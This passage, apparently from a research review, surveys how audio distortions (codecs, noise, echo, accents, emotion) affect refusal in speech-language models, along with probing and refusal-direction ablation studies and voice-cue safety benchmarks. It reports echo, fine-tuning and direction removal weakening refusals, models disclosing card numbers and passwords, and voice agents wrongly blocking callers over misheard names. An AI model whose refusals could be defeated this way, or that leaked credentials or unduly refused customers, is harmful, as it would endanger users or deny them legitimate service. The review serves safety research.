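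Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, measured how much adding noise to speech changes its codec tokens. They ran three collections of speech, each about ten hours long, through 13 codecs. Each recording had a clean version, a version with white noise and a version with real background noise from places such as a cafeteria or a bus. The noise had the same power as the speech. For codecs with several codebooks, they examined only the first codebook.

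Token error rate compares the clean and noisy tokens using the same calculation as word error rate. It averaged between 66% and 100%, depending on the codec and the noise, so about two-thirds or more of the tokens changed even though the speaker had said exactly the same thing.

In codecs with several codebooks, white noise usually caused the same few codes to repeat. On clean speech, SpeechTokenizer, which was designed for spoken language models, used the equivalent of about 650 equally common codes. With white noise, that number fell to about 37. Real background noise usually made the tokens repeat less and the next one harder to predict. A tokeniser trained for speech recognition kept nearly the same variety of codes under white noise.

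These error rates probably overstate the damage to meaning. Swapping a token for one that sounds almost identical counts as a full error, even though a language model may have learned to treat the two alike. The noise was also far louder than the distortion on a typical phone line. Park and colleagues did not test reverberation or channel distortion, so their results do not show how many tokens a telephone codec would change.

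### Words lost to compression

Tseng and Harwath added noise or reverberation to clean speech, compressed it with five neural codecs and transcribed the result with Whisper. They compared each transcript with that of the same noisy speech before compression, which separates the codec's errors from those due to noise alone. At its highest bitrate, DAC preserved the most words, while SpeechTokenizer and HiFi-Codec lost many more. This is partly because DAC ran at 24 kbit/s, SpeechTokenizer at 4 and HiFi-Codec at 3. At 3 kbit/s, another codec, EnCodec, did better than DAC in most conditions.

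They also tested whether each codec treated a mixture of two sounds as the sum of its parts:

f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y)

Here X could be speech, Y the sound of a fan, and f the process of compressing and restoring a sound. If the equation held, the codec would preserve the speech equally well with or without the fan. Neural codecs only approximate this, generally more closely at higher bitrates. Compression can therefore make noise more harmful to speech, so testing noise and compression separately could miss part of their combined effect.

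Accented speech is another difficult case. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, passed recordings through seven neural codecs at various settings. For speech recognition, they used 49 recordings of conversations in African-accented English and the recogniser Whisper-large-v3. These are some of the results:

| Codec | Bitrate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
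| None | | 17.3% |
| DAC | 24 kbit/s | 29.2% |
| EnCodec | 24 kbit/s | 29.4% |
| EnCodec | 6 kbit/s | 32.5% |
| EnCodec | 3 kbit/s | 37.3% |
| SemantiCodec | 1.4 kbit/s | 35.9% |
| SemantiCodec | 0.31 kbit/s | 76.2% |
| WavTokenizer, 40 tokens a second | about 0.5 kbit/s | 68.5% |

Errors clearly increase as the bitrate falls. The 12-point increase from no codec to the best codecs is less certain, because DAC at 24 kbit/s barely altered speech in the tests by Park and colleagues. For DAC at 8 kbit/s, the paper's main results give an error rate of 29.7%, but a later experiment with the same recogniser gives 21.2%, so something other than compression may have added errors to the main results. The study also has no matching set of American or British conversations, so it does not show that codecs harm recognition of African accents more than others.

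The WavTokenizer result matters for models that take tokens as input, because this setting has the same token rate as the Apertus tokeniser. Okocha and Grant transcribed audio reconstructed from the tokens. A language model trained directly on the tokens might recover more words, but it could not recover information that the tokens no longer contain.

Poor compression can also be hard to notice. On the conversations, that WavTokenizer setting ranked 28th for word errors but first on NISQA, an automatic quality score that predicts how listeners would rate a recording. The decoder had apparently produced clean-sounding speech with the wrong words. Fine-tuning a codec can prevent some of these errors. After Okocha and Grant trained part of DAC on 35 hours of African-accented speech, its error rate fell from 21.2% to 17.8% with the same recogniser.

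Compression can worsen a model's performance even when people find the sound acceptable. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested ten detectors of synthetic speech on audio that an automatic score rated acceptable to listeners. The detectors were robust to noise but much less so to compression, especially by neural codecs. Refusal in speech-language models may be less sensitive to compression, because these models mainly need the words, while detectors depend on faint traces that compression erases.

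### Voice agents on telephone audio

Companies already use speech-language models to answer customers' calls. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial voice systems, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, on 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. A simulated caller spoke to each system, and a task counted as a success if the company's database ended up in the correct state and the system had given the caller the required information.

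In calls with American accents and no background noise, the systems completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks. With noise, varied accents, interruptions and lost audio, they completed between 26% and 38%. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text.

The gap between text and speech does not measure the effect of a phone line, because every call used G.711 at 8,000 samples a second, even those labelled clean. The text results also come from GPT-5, which is a different model from the voice systems. Rerunning the clean calls without the codec would isolate its effect, and the benchmark's settings allow this.

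Ray and colleagues tested other factors one at a time on the 114 retail tasks. The average success rate was 55% in clean calls, 51% with background noise, muffled speech and lost audio combined, 47% with interruptions and other natural turn-taking, and 44% with varied accents. The simulated line lost an average of 2% of the audio, in bursts. Noise and a bad line together did modest harm, since a drop of four points is about five tasks per system, but their separate effects are unknown.

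The benchmark has no harmful requests, but some of its failures resemble wrongful refusals. Many conversations failed when the system had to confirm the caller's identity, because it misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out. Customers with ordinary requests then could not proceed. Telephone audio weakens "s" and "f" sounds, which may contribute to these errors, although the results cannot show whether it does.

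### The whisper edit as a filter

The whisper effect that Roh and colleagues applied to their clips is the closest thing to a test of how a poor connection affects refusals. Their code reduces the volume to 30%, weakens high frequencies with a low-pass filter and adds white noise. It then scales the clip back up to full volume, so the initial reduction only makes the noise louder relative to the voice. If the speech starts with a power of 0.01, as in the earlier example, the final signal-to-noise ratio is at most about 16 decibels.

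The filter is harsher than a telephone's. It starts at 1,500 hertz, and by the paper's formula it weakens a sound at 3,000 hertz by a factor of about 250. The result does not resemble a real whisper, because the edit keeps the pitch and removes the high frequencies. People whisper without vibrating their vocal folds, which removes the pitch and leaves relatively more high-frequency sound.

The whisper effect had little effect on safety wherever the published figures look sound. For the American voice, it raised the average unsafe-response rate over the five models by 0.1 percentage points. This figure is slightly doubtful because three models have almost exactly the same rates for whisper as for echo, though rates this low can match by chance. Repeated entries make the results for most other languages unreliable, but the French results show no sign of copying.

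In the same study, the filter and a single echo left speech about equally easy to transcribe, which allows a rare comparison between two kinds of distortion. The table shows this comparison without the Kenyan voice, which had the 346% error rate, or the two models with suspect echo results for French.

| Speech | Word error rate, echo | Word error rate, filter and noise | Rise in unsafe responses, echo | Rise in unsafe responses, filter and noise |
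|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 9.3% | 9.2% | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Five trained accents of English | 10.5% | 11.2% | +7.3 | +1.2 |
| French, three models | 13.0% | 12.9% | +8.3 | +1.8 |

For accented English and French, echo raised the unsafe-response rate several times as much as the filter did, although Whisper made about the same number of errors on both. If misheard words were the only reason for unsafe answers, the two effects should have been similar. Echo may weaken refusal in some way that filtering does not, perhaps because overlapping syllables are rarer in training data than muffled recordings. However, the errors may have fallen on more important words in one condition than in the other, and all five models share parts of Whisper. The comparison is still some of the better evidence against a single weakness triggered by any loss of sound quality.

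### Testing compression by itself

No published test seems to have measured how compression alone affects refusals. Feng and colleagues' 2026 comparison included Opus at 16 and 24 kbit/s, MP3 at 24 and 32 kbit/s, and conversions to lower sampling rates, but they mixed these with seven other kinds of edit and pooled the results. Eight of the nine settings in this category changed the clip, so most of the random variants included some compression or resampling. Qwen3-Omni still gave an unsafe answer to at least one variant of only one request in 100. Mild compression of clear English therefore seems to have little effect on that model, but this result is not evidence about lower bitrates, lost packets or models that refuse less reliably.

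A proper test would play the same harmful and harmless requests through each of these ten conditions and compare every answer with the one for the original clip:

| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Conversion to 8,000 samples a second and back, without a codec | Effect of losing high frequencies |
| G.711 | Any further effect of the telephone codec |
| Opus at 24, 12 and 6 kbit/s | Whether the effect grows as the bitrate falls |
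| MP3 at 24 kbit/s | Effect of a different conventional codec |
| A neural codec at 6 and 1.5 kbit/s | Effect of learned compression |
| Opus at 24 kbit/s with 5% of packets lost, either scattered or in bursts | Effect of lost packets, and whether their pattern matters |

A model might fail on telephone audio only because the audio lacks high frequencies, so the difference between G.711 and simple resampling is important. The two packet-loss conditions need the same number of missing packets, and each request should lose the same packets for every model. For models that read tokens, the tester should also count how many tokens change and check whether the requests with the most changed tokens are also the ones with changed answers.

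With ten comparisons, the significance threshold for each falls to 0.5%. If nine answers became unsafe under one condition and none became safe, the exact coin-toss probability would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%, which is below that threshold. Nine of 520 harmful requests is 1.7%, so the test could detect a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the best case, and would need a larger rise if some answers also became safe.

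The harmless requests should include some with names, drug doses and spelled-out words, because recognizing these depends most on the consonants that a phone line weakens. A caller who is refused an answer about a safe dose of a common medicine may not be able to tell that the connection caused the refusal.

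## What happens to the variation inside the model

The tests described so far compare the sound that goes into a model with the answer that comes out, so they cannot show whether anger, crowd noise and echo make refusal fail for the same reason. To find out, some researchers record the vectors that a request produces at each stage inside the model. In a few studies, they also alter those vectors to see whether the answer changes.

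### Three hypotheses and what they predict

The frontend might have a single weakness, in which the encoder and projector turn any sound unlike clean speech into vectors that the language model does not connect with the requests it learned to refuse. Alternatively, changes of speaker and changes of channel might cause different failures, so that a model could handle accents but fail under echo. Or the problem might be in the language model, if its refusal mechanism is so weakly tied to speech that any unusual input makes it fail.

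A simplified picture of refusal helps to tell these apart. Suppose the model refuses whenever a score is above zero, and the score is

g(e) = w · e + b

Here e is the vector for the request, w is the direction towards refusal, and b is a constant. If a change in the sound moves the vector from e to e′, the score changes by w · (e′ − e). Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, use the same formula for speech tasks in general and point out that a shift at right angles to w, however large, has no effect on the score.

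In an invented example, a request is at (3, 1), with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is 3. Fan noise moves it 6.0 units to (2.5, 7), and the model still refuses because the score drops only to 2.5. An echo moves it a shorter distance, 3.6 units to (−0.5, 2), but the score drops to −0.5 and the model answers.

The three hypotheses predict different things:

| | Shared frontend weakness | Separate weaknesses | Weak refusal mechanism |
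|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that fail | Mostly the same under every change | Different ones for speaker and channel changes | Mostly the same: those with a low score when the speech is clean |
| Word error rate | Equal damage to the words brings equal loss of refusal, whatever caused it | The relation differs between speaker and channel changes | Refusal can fail even when the words stay clear |
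| Shift in the frontend's vectors | The same direction for every change | Different directions for speaker and channel changes | Any direction |
| Models with the same encoder but different language models | Fail in similar ways | Share the weaknesses that arise in the encoder | Can differ greatly |

Two changes to the audio would cause much the same requests to fail whether the cause is a shared frontend weakness or a weak refusal mechanism. If each change lowers every score by about the same amount, the requests that started closest to zero fail first under both. To tell these causes apart, a tester would have to check whether a request's score on clean speech predicts failure better than the number of words the frontend loses does.

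If the same requests fail under two changes to the audio, that could be evidence against the model having separate weaknesses, but only if one change affects the speaker and the other affects the channel. Qian and Li found that the same requests tended to fail in all their versions, but those versions differed only in the manner of speaking.

### Plots of the models' layers

A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, each revising the output of the one before. For *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng and colleagues recorded these vectors while three models processed edited and unedited clips of the explicit questions. They chose Qwen2-Audio as a robust model, MiniCPM-o-2.6 as a moderately robust one and SALMONN-7B as a vulnerable one. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours in the original space stay close.

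In all three models, the encoder's output grouped by type of edit. For example, questions with crowd noise landed near each other, regardless of their content. In Qwen2-Audio, the points had regrouped by meaning by layer 8 of the language model, and by layer 31 the edited clips lay among the originals. MiniCPM-o-2.6 began to regroup earlier, but its points were still somewhat scattered at layer 27. In SALMONN-7B, the edits stayed in separate groups through layer 31. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-Audio evens out the edits as it processes them, and that SALMONN-7B is vulnerable because it does not.

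The t-SNE plots cannot establish that explanation, though it is plausible and would mean that the important differences between models arise after the encoder. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances, so the gap between two groups in a plot does not measure how far apart they are in the model. The plots also do not show whether an edit moved the questions' vectors towards refusal, away from it or at right angles to it. Questions edited in two different ways could form separate groups even if both edits pushed the vectors in the same direction by different amounts.

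The models' behaviour also fits the explanation only partly. Some edits sharply raised SALMONN-7B's unsafe-response rate and others lowered it, and separate groups alone cannot explain changes in opposite directions. Crowd noise nearly halved the rate in Qwen2-Audio, which should not have happened if the model had come to treat noisy and clean questions alike.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. A model that cannot understand an edited question cannot group it by meaning, so poor comprehension alone would keep the edits separate inside the model. With only three models, the order of robustness would also match the order of mixing by chance one time in six.

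### Speaking style that survives in the layers

Points that look merged on a plot can still carry the information that once separated them. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (*Heard but Not Heeded*, 2026) tested for this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the speech from the vectors of a single layer. They used human recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered, and tested each probe on a speaker it had not been trained on. Random guessing among the seven styles would be right 14% of the time.

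| Where the probe reads the style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, best layer | 82% | 85% |
| Projector | 79% | 81% |
| Middle of the language model | 79% | 78% |
| Last layer of the language model | 79% | 74% |
| The model's own description of the tone | 20% | 54% |

Qwen2-Audio's edited clips had merged with the originals in the t-SNE plots, but a probe could still identify the style from the model's last layer almost as well as from its encoder. The contrast is clearer in the recogniser Whisper. Its vectors for any two styles scored at least 0.92 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry, but a probe on the last layer still identified the style about 82% of the time.

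Qwen2-Audio used little of this information, as the last row of the table shows. When Koduru and colleagues asked it to describe the tone, its answers depended almost entirely on the words. It recognised whispering about 1% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni has a nearly identical encoder but was much more sensitive to the sound. Koduru and colleagues attribute this to its training to produce speech as well as text, but this is one comparison between two models that also differ in other ways, including the projector.

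Another study of Qwen2.5-Omni suggests that cues about the speaker disappear in the later layers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, trained probes for age, gender and emotion on the 28 language-model layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. The probes' accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and ended near chance. What the speaker wanted done, such as switching on a light, became much easier to predict at layer 7 and stayed that way until layer 14. Between layers 7 and 14, the vectors for a child's and an adult's reading of the same sentence also became more alike.

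The two studies disagree about how much of the variation survives to the last layer, possibly because their methods differ. Yang and colleagues used synthetic speech and only 100 clips per category, a small number for learning a pattern in vectors with thousands of entries. Koduru and colleagues included whispering and laughter, which are easier to detect than a sad or fearful tone. Testing both sets of clips with the same probe would show how much of the fading is real. For now, it is safer to conclude that middle layers make meaning easier to read and speaker cues somewhat harder to read, by an amount that depends on the cue.

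Pitch and speaker identity fade at different rates. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) probed Gemma 4 12B, which feeds 40-millisecond slices of raw sound into the language model without an encoder. The probe could not read pitch from the first vectors. It accounted for 93% of the variation in pitch by layer 4, but only 24% at layer 48, the last. Speech sounds were easiest to identify at layer 11. Deeper in the model, speech sounds and speaker identity became much harder to read, while the speaker's gender remained easier to read.

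Gemma 4 12B could help to separate the hypotheses. If an instruction-trained version failed under the same edits as models built on Whisper, a fault specific to Whisper could not fully explain the failures. The comparison would not be entirely clear-cut, because the early layers of Gemma's language model do what an encoder does in other models. Rahul and colleagues probed the base model, before instruction training, and did not test refusals.

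### Noise that the encoder keeps

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, found that Whisper keeps information about background sound in its internal vectors, although engineers had long assumed that a recogniser handles noise by removing it from them. The team left Whisper unchanged and trained a small classifier on its encoder to identify 50 kinds of everyday sound. Using only the last layer, the classifier was right 87% of the time. In the other recognisers they tested, deeper layers held less and less information about background sound.

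Whisper also transcribed speech most accurately over the kinds of noise it could identify. Gong and colleagues infer that it first represents the noise and then takes it into account when working out the words. The classifier received the sounds without speech, so the experiment does not directly show how much information about the noise remains in the model when someone is talking.

If a working encoder retains information about background noise, its output will group by noise type even when it has captured every word correctly. The grouping at the encoder in the layer plots is therefore not a sign of a fault.

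Kovalev and Manocha tested the link between shifted vectors and lost accuracy in eight encoders, including two versions of Whisper. They added sounds such as church bells, insects and breaking glass to speech, and measured how far the encoder's average vector moved. When the sounds played throughout the recording, those that moved the vector more also did more harm to speech recognition and three other tasks, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88.

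This pattern did not hold when the same sound moved between the words and the pauses. Quiet to moderate noise usually shifted the average vector more when it fell in the pauses, but it caused fewer word errors there. When the speech had ten times the amplitude of the noise, continuous sounds raised the word error rate by 5.6 points if they overlapped the words and by 0.5 points if they fell in the pauses. Noise in a pause also altered the vectors of nearby speech that it did not overlap. An encoder's output can therefore change substantially while the words remain nearly as easy to recover.

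Reverberation gives another reason to doubt that the size of a shift matters most. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) compares how strongly different encoders react to damaged sound. On its normalised scale, Whisper scored 0.23 for noise and 0.14 for reverberation, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 for VGGish, an older encoder for general sounds. Yet reverberation, not noise, has caused the largest rises in unsafe answers from Whisper-based models. The safety tests used different recordings and much harsher reverberation, so the comparison is only suggestive. Reverberation may move the vectors a short way in a direction that matters for refusal.

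### Removing the refusal direction

Probes show what someone could read from a layer, not what the model uses. To find out what refusal depends on, Foo and Lee altered the vectors themselves. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, such as a question about how security teams contain malicious software, and had a synthetic voice read them all. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to a length of one. This gave the refusal direction r. They could then remove that direction from any vector x:

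x − (x · r) r

The result has no component along r and is otherwise the same as x. It was also rescaled to the length of x, so that a shorter vector could not explain the effect.

Foo and Lee measured refusal at the first token of the answer. The margin G is the logarithm of the total probability of words that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", divided by the total for words that usually open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They tested harmful requests from categories of harm they had not used to calculate the direction. In Qwen2.5-Omni the margin for these requests averaged 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1 for a refusal. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the margin to −0.25, slightly in favour of complying. Removing the equivalent direction from the projector's output lowered it by only 0.013, about as much as removing a random direction.

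The other four models showed the same contrast between the language model and the point where sound enters it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction calculated from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one calculated from speech. This is good evidence that the model refuses spoken requests largely by using what it learned from text.

The experiment also shows why probes alone can be misleading. At layer 8, the vectors separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there had only about a seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16. Later layers may partly compensate for removing the direction at a single layer, so even this method does not pinpoint where in the model refusal arises.

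Part of the effect came from phrasing, because the harmless requests followed templates and the harmful ones did not. When Foo and Lee recalculated the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, though it was still far larger than at layer 8. A lower margin did not always produce a harmful answer. Removing the direction turned three quarters of the refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni but none in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

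These results make it unlikely that the frontend contains the refusal mechanism, but the frontend could still cause failures. Replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7, so refusing speech depends on that output. If echo garbled it, the language model might not receive the information it needs to refuse. Foo and Lee did not vary accent, emotion or noise. Measuring the margin for clean and echoing versions of their clips would show whether echo lowers it while the words are still recognisable, as we would expect if the refusal mechanism were weak.

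### Moving speech closer to text

The best causal evidence for a weak refusal mechanism comes from Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They averaged the differences between the vectors for typed requests and those for versions of the same requests that used images, sound or both. They then removed any part of this average along the refusal direction. The remainder, which they call drift, measures how far an input lies from ordinary text. In all three models they tested, requests with more drift got more unsafe answers, and the refusal direction was worse at separating harmful requests the model refused from those it answered.

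They then subtracted the drift while the model was reading the request. When they adjusted the amount subtracted for each input, the unsafe-response rate for spoken requests on one benchmark fell from 57% to 9% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 58% to 14% in MiniCPM-o-4.5, and from 21% to 9% in Qwen3-Omni.

After the new correction, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on ordinary questions about audio was 67%, compared with 66% before correction, so garbled answers do not explain the fall in the rate. An earlier correction method cut the rate to 1%, but it also reduced accuracy to 3%.

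Because the drift was at right angles to the refusal direction, subtracting it could not raise the refusal score at the same layer. The score rose in later layers, and much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The simplified formula does not cover this effect because it describes a single layer. In a real model, a shift that does not affect refusal at one layer can weaken it in later layers.

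The study averages the drift over images, video and sound, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an accent or a noisy room. But the same method could test the three hypotheses directly. A tester would calculate a separate shift for each factor from pairs of clean and altered clips, then subtract the shift for echo from clips with crowd noise or an angry voice. If the model refused again on those clips, the factors would share a cause. If subtracting the shift restored refusals only for clips with echo, the weaknesses would be at least partly separate. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

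### Refusal that disappears while the encoder stays the same

Roh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless spoken questions and answers. The unsafe-response rate on AdvBench rose from between 0.2% and 7.7% to as much as 87% in some conditions. They had frozen the encoders, so a harmful request produced exactly the same encoder output before and after fine-tuning, and a change in the language model was therefore enough to remove refusal.

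After Audio Flamingo 3 was trained on spoken questions, the average position of harmful requests along the refusal direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34, and the unsafe-response rate rose from 7.7% to 20.2%. Training the same model on transcripts of those questions left the refusal signal near its original strength and lowered the rate to 2.1%. One proposed explanation is that this model's projector places speech in a region far from text, where training on audio can erode refusal without anything to reinforce it.

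The results for Qwen2.5-Omni support this account less. Training on audio weakened the signal from about 310 to 37, and training on text weakened it to 42. Roh and colleagues describe the effect of text as deeper, but at this setting text training left the signal slightly stronger and still led to more unsafe answers (16.4%, against 9.4% after audio training). The direction is also doubtful for this model because Roh and colleagues calculated it by comparing requests the original model had refused with those it had answered, and it had answered only one of 520. Much of the direction may reflect the peculiarities of that one request.

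The study describes the damage as a loss of refusal without a loss of recognition. When a typed instruction told the models to refuse harmful requests, compliance on AdvBench fell below 1% in all three, so they could evidently still tell which requests were harmful. This is stronger evidence than the frozen encoder, which does not prove that recognition survived because the language model also has to recognise the harm.

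In a small additional experiment, Roh and colleagues added café or traffic noise to Kimi-Audio's training questions, and both noises moved the vectors by similar amounts. The unsafe-response rate was 1.0% after training with café noise and 18.5% after training with traffic noise, compared with 87.1% without noise. They take this as a sign that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size. But when they trained the same model on random selections of clean questions, the rate was 5%, 3% or 33%, depending on how much data they used. One run with each noise is too little to support much of a conclusion, and the noise was in the training data rather than in the harmful requests.

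### The hypotheses factor by factor

Genuine accents in English do little to weaken refusal. If any unusual input were enough to defeat it, the Kenyan voice that Whisper transcribed badly should have drawn more unsafe answers than it did. The extra rise in unsafe answers when an accent was combined with echo suggests that the effects of speaker and channel are not fully separate. That rise could come from the Whisper components that those models share or from their language models.

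The evidence on emotion differs between models. Qwen2-Audio retains speaking style through its last layer but barely uses it when describing tone. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that emotion hardly affected the model's refusals, but it makes the much larger effects that Qian and Li reported for the same model harder to explain. MiniCPM-o-2.6 did respond to strong anger, but researchers have plotted its layers only for other audio edits, including laughter and screaming, so how an angry voice leads to an unsafe answer is unknown.

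The results for speed, pitch and loudness are the hardest to explain by a single frontend weakness. Fast speech has opposite effects on the two SALMONN models, which is hard to explain this way unless only one of them lost the meaning. The layer plots show that SALMONN-7B keeps these edits apart, but that would happen under any of the three hypotheses.

A good encoder can preserve both the words and the background noise. The opposite results for SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio therefore probably arise largely after the encoder, though that part of the model includes the projector as well as the refusal mechanism.

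Reverberation is the factor most likely to expose a specific weakness in the model. Echo did more harm than filtering at similar word error rates, and a division between speaker and channel cannot explain the difference because both are channel factors. The refusal mechanism may be reliable when the model's internal representation shifts in some directions but weak when it shifts in others, or the encoder may represent overlapping syllables in a way the language model has rarely seen.

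There is too little evidence to draw a conclusion about compression in models that use continuous vectors. In models that use discrete tokens, the tokeniser could be a separate source of weakness. Tseng and Harwath found differences between neural codecs, so two models with the same language model and safety training could respond differently to the same noisy call solely because of their tokenisers.

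## When the voice or the scene should change the answer

A model should refuse to explain how to make an illegal drug regardless of the caller's accent or the quality of the line. For requests like that, any change in the answer caused by the sound is a mistake. For many ordinary requests, though, the sound can be a good reason to change the answer. If an adult asks how to cut vegetables with a kitchen knife, the model should explain how to hold it, but if a six-year-old asks in the same words, the model should say that a parent needs to be in the room.

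Unlike an accent or a codec, a child's voice helps predict what will happen if the model answers. Slurred speech may do the same when the speaker wants driving directions, and so may background voices when the question is about a medical diagnosis. A model trained to ignore everything in the sound except the words would pass every test of robustness to accent, noise and compression, but it would also teach a child to use a knife. A cascade has this problem by design, because its language model receives only a transcript.

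### Harmful words in text, clean speech and varied speech

*VoxSafeBench* tests both kinds of request. It has 22 tasks in English and Chinese, with 26,372 items on safety, fairness and privacy, divided into two tiers. In the first tier, the problem is in the words, so the sound should make no difference. Each item exists as text, as clean speech and as varied speech, which mixes accents, ages and emotions and adds noise or music to 30% of the clips. These are the refusal rates for openly harmful requests in English:

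| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

The models refuse about as reliably in speech as in text, and varying the speech changed no English refusal rate by more than 0.7 points. In Chinese, all six models refused less often when the speech varied, as did the "thinking" versions of two of them, which reason before answering. The drops were small, from 0.4 to 3.4 points, and can't be traced to one factor because the varied set pools all the factors.

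Results were worse for private information. When users asked Gemini-3-Pro to repeat, format or save credentials such as card numbers and passwords, it disclosed them in 24% of cases in text, 78% in clean speech and 81% in varied speech. Nearly all of the increase came from switching from text to speech, and varying the voice added little. The scoring rule is strict, since reading a customer's own card number back to them is sometimes useful.

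### Harmless words with a warning in the sound

In the second tier, the words are harmless and only the sound suggests a risk. To check this, the researchers gave each transcript to a text model and then to a human reviewer, who confirmed that a neutral adult in a quiet room could expect a straight answer. They rewrote or dropped the items that failed. They also gave every model a standing instruction that the best answer might depend on who was speaking, how they spoke and what was in the background. The instruction did not say which cue was present, but it probably made the models more sensitive to these cues than in normal use.

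The table shows how often each model mentioned the cue and then either warned the user or declined, averaged over both languages. The last column shows the safest result among three text models that read the transcript with the cue written out, for example as "The speaker is a child".

| Cue | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Omni, thinking | Gemini-3-Pro | Text models, cue written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
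| Child's voice | 0% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| Angry voice | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| Slurred speech | 2.7% | 12.6% | 25.9% | 76.1% | 100% |
| Child in the background | 0% | 0.5% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Offensive or explicit background sound | 2.8% | 8.8% | 13.8% | 50.9% | 100% |
| Bystanders during a private question | 8.3% | 14.3% | 50.3% | 94.3% | 100% |

In one example published with *VoxSafeBench*, a slurring speaker asked how to drive more steadily after picking up a child. GPT-4o-Audio recommended a constant speed and gentle braking. Gemini-3-Pro told the speaker not to start the car.

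A smaller test by Yang and colleagues gave similar results for children. They used synthetic child voices to ask 70 questions about everyday dangers, such as mending a lamp or getting a ball off a roof. Qwen2.5-Omni gave an answer suitable for a child to 5 of the questions, and Kimi-Audio to 3. In a larger set, a child and an adult each asked the same questions. About half of each model's answers suited the speaker and nearly all the rest suited the other age group, as would happen if a model treated everyone as an adult.

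*VoxSafeBench* gives no credit for a careful answer that doesn't mention the cue. Kimi-Audio answered only a third of the children's questions directly, but it almost never mentioned that the speaker was a child. The other two-thirds of its answers were generic, off-topic or broken. The low percentages in the table therefore make dangerous advice look more common than it was, although GPT-4o-Audio did answer all of the children's questions directly.

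### Not hearing a cue and not acting on it

A model may answer a child like an adult because it did not notice the child's voice, because it noticed but did not use the information, or because it would not change its answer even if it knew. To separate these causes, the researchers kept the recordings and replaced the request with a direct question, such as whether the voice was a child's or an adult's. They also gave the same model the cue in writing. Here are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

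| Cue | Identified it when asked | Acted on it in the recording | Acted on it in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83% | 40% | 85% |
| Angry voice | 64% | 16% | 32% |
| Slurred speech | 93% | 76% | 92% |
| Child in the background | 85% | 43% | 75% |
| Bystanders | 92% | 94% | 100% |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually identify a child's voice and could usually adapt its answer for a child, but it often failed to adapt its answer based on the voice. The standard version of Qwen3-Omni showed a more extreme gap, identifying 90% of the child voices but acting on only 0.5%. MiMo-Audio identified only 1%, so it failed at the earlier step of recognizing the voice. Even when the speaker's anger was stated in writing, Gemini-3-Pro responded to it only 32% of the time. That may be a gap in its training, or a reasonable disagreement about whether an angry person who asks how to use a kitchen knife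 needs calming down.

The direct questions probably overstate how well the models hear a speaker's age. Guessing on a two-way question should be right about half the time if the clips are evenly split, so MiMo-Audio's score of 1% implies that nearly all the speakers were children. A model that tends to answer "child" would then score well even if it was poor at telling ages apart by voice. When the choice was between a child, a middle-aged adult and an older adult, Qwen3-Omni was right 59% of the time, Gemini-3-Pro 76% and people 95%. The written cue also does more than supply the speaker's age, because stating it suggests that age matters.

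Neither problem can plausibly explain a gap as large as 90% versus 0.5%. The result also agrees with Koduru and colleagues' finding that speaking style is still represented inside models that make little use of it.

Synthetic speech does not seem to be the main cause of the failures either. With the human recordings mentioned earlier, the average rate of suitable responses rose from 5.5% to 8.5% for anger and fell from 44.2% to 41.3% for bystanders. But these recordings did not include child speakers or slurred speech, so the results for those two cues depend on mostly synthetic clips.

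A further control checked for false alarms by asking models whether a recording was suitable, for example as teaching material, given its background sounds. They correctly judged 47% of the unsuitable recordings and 91% of otherwise identical ones with harmless sounds. *VoxSafeBench* has no equivalent figure for how often models mistake adults for children or sober people for drunk ones.

### Voices that influence decisions they shouldn't

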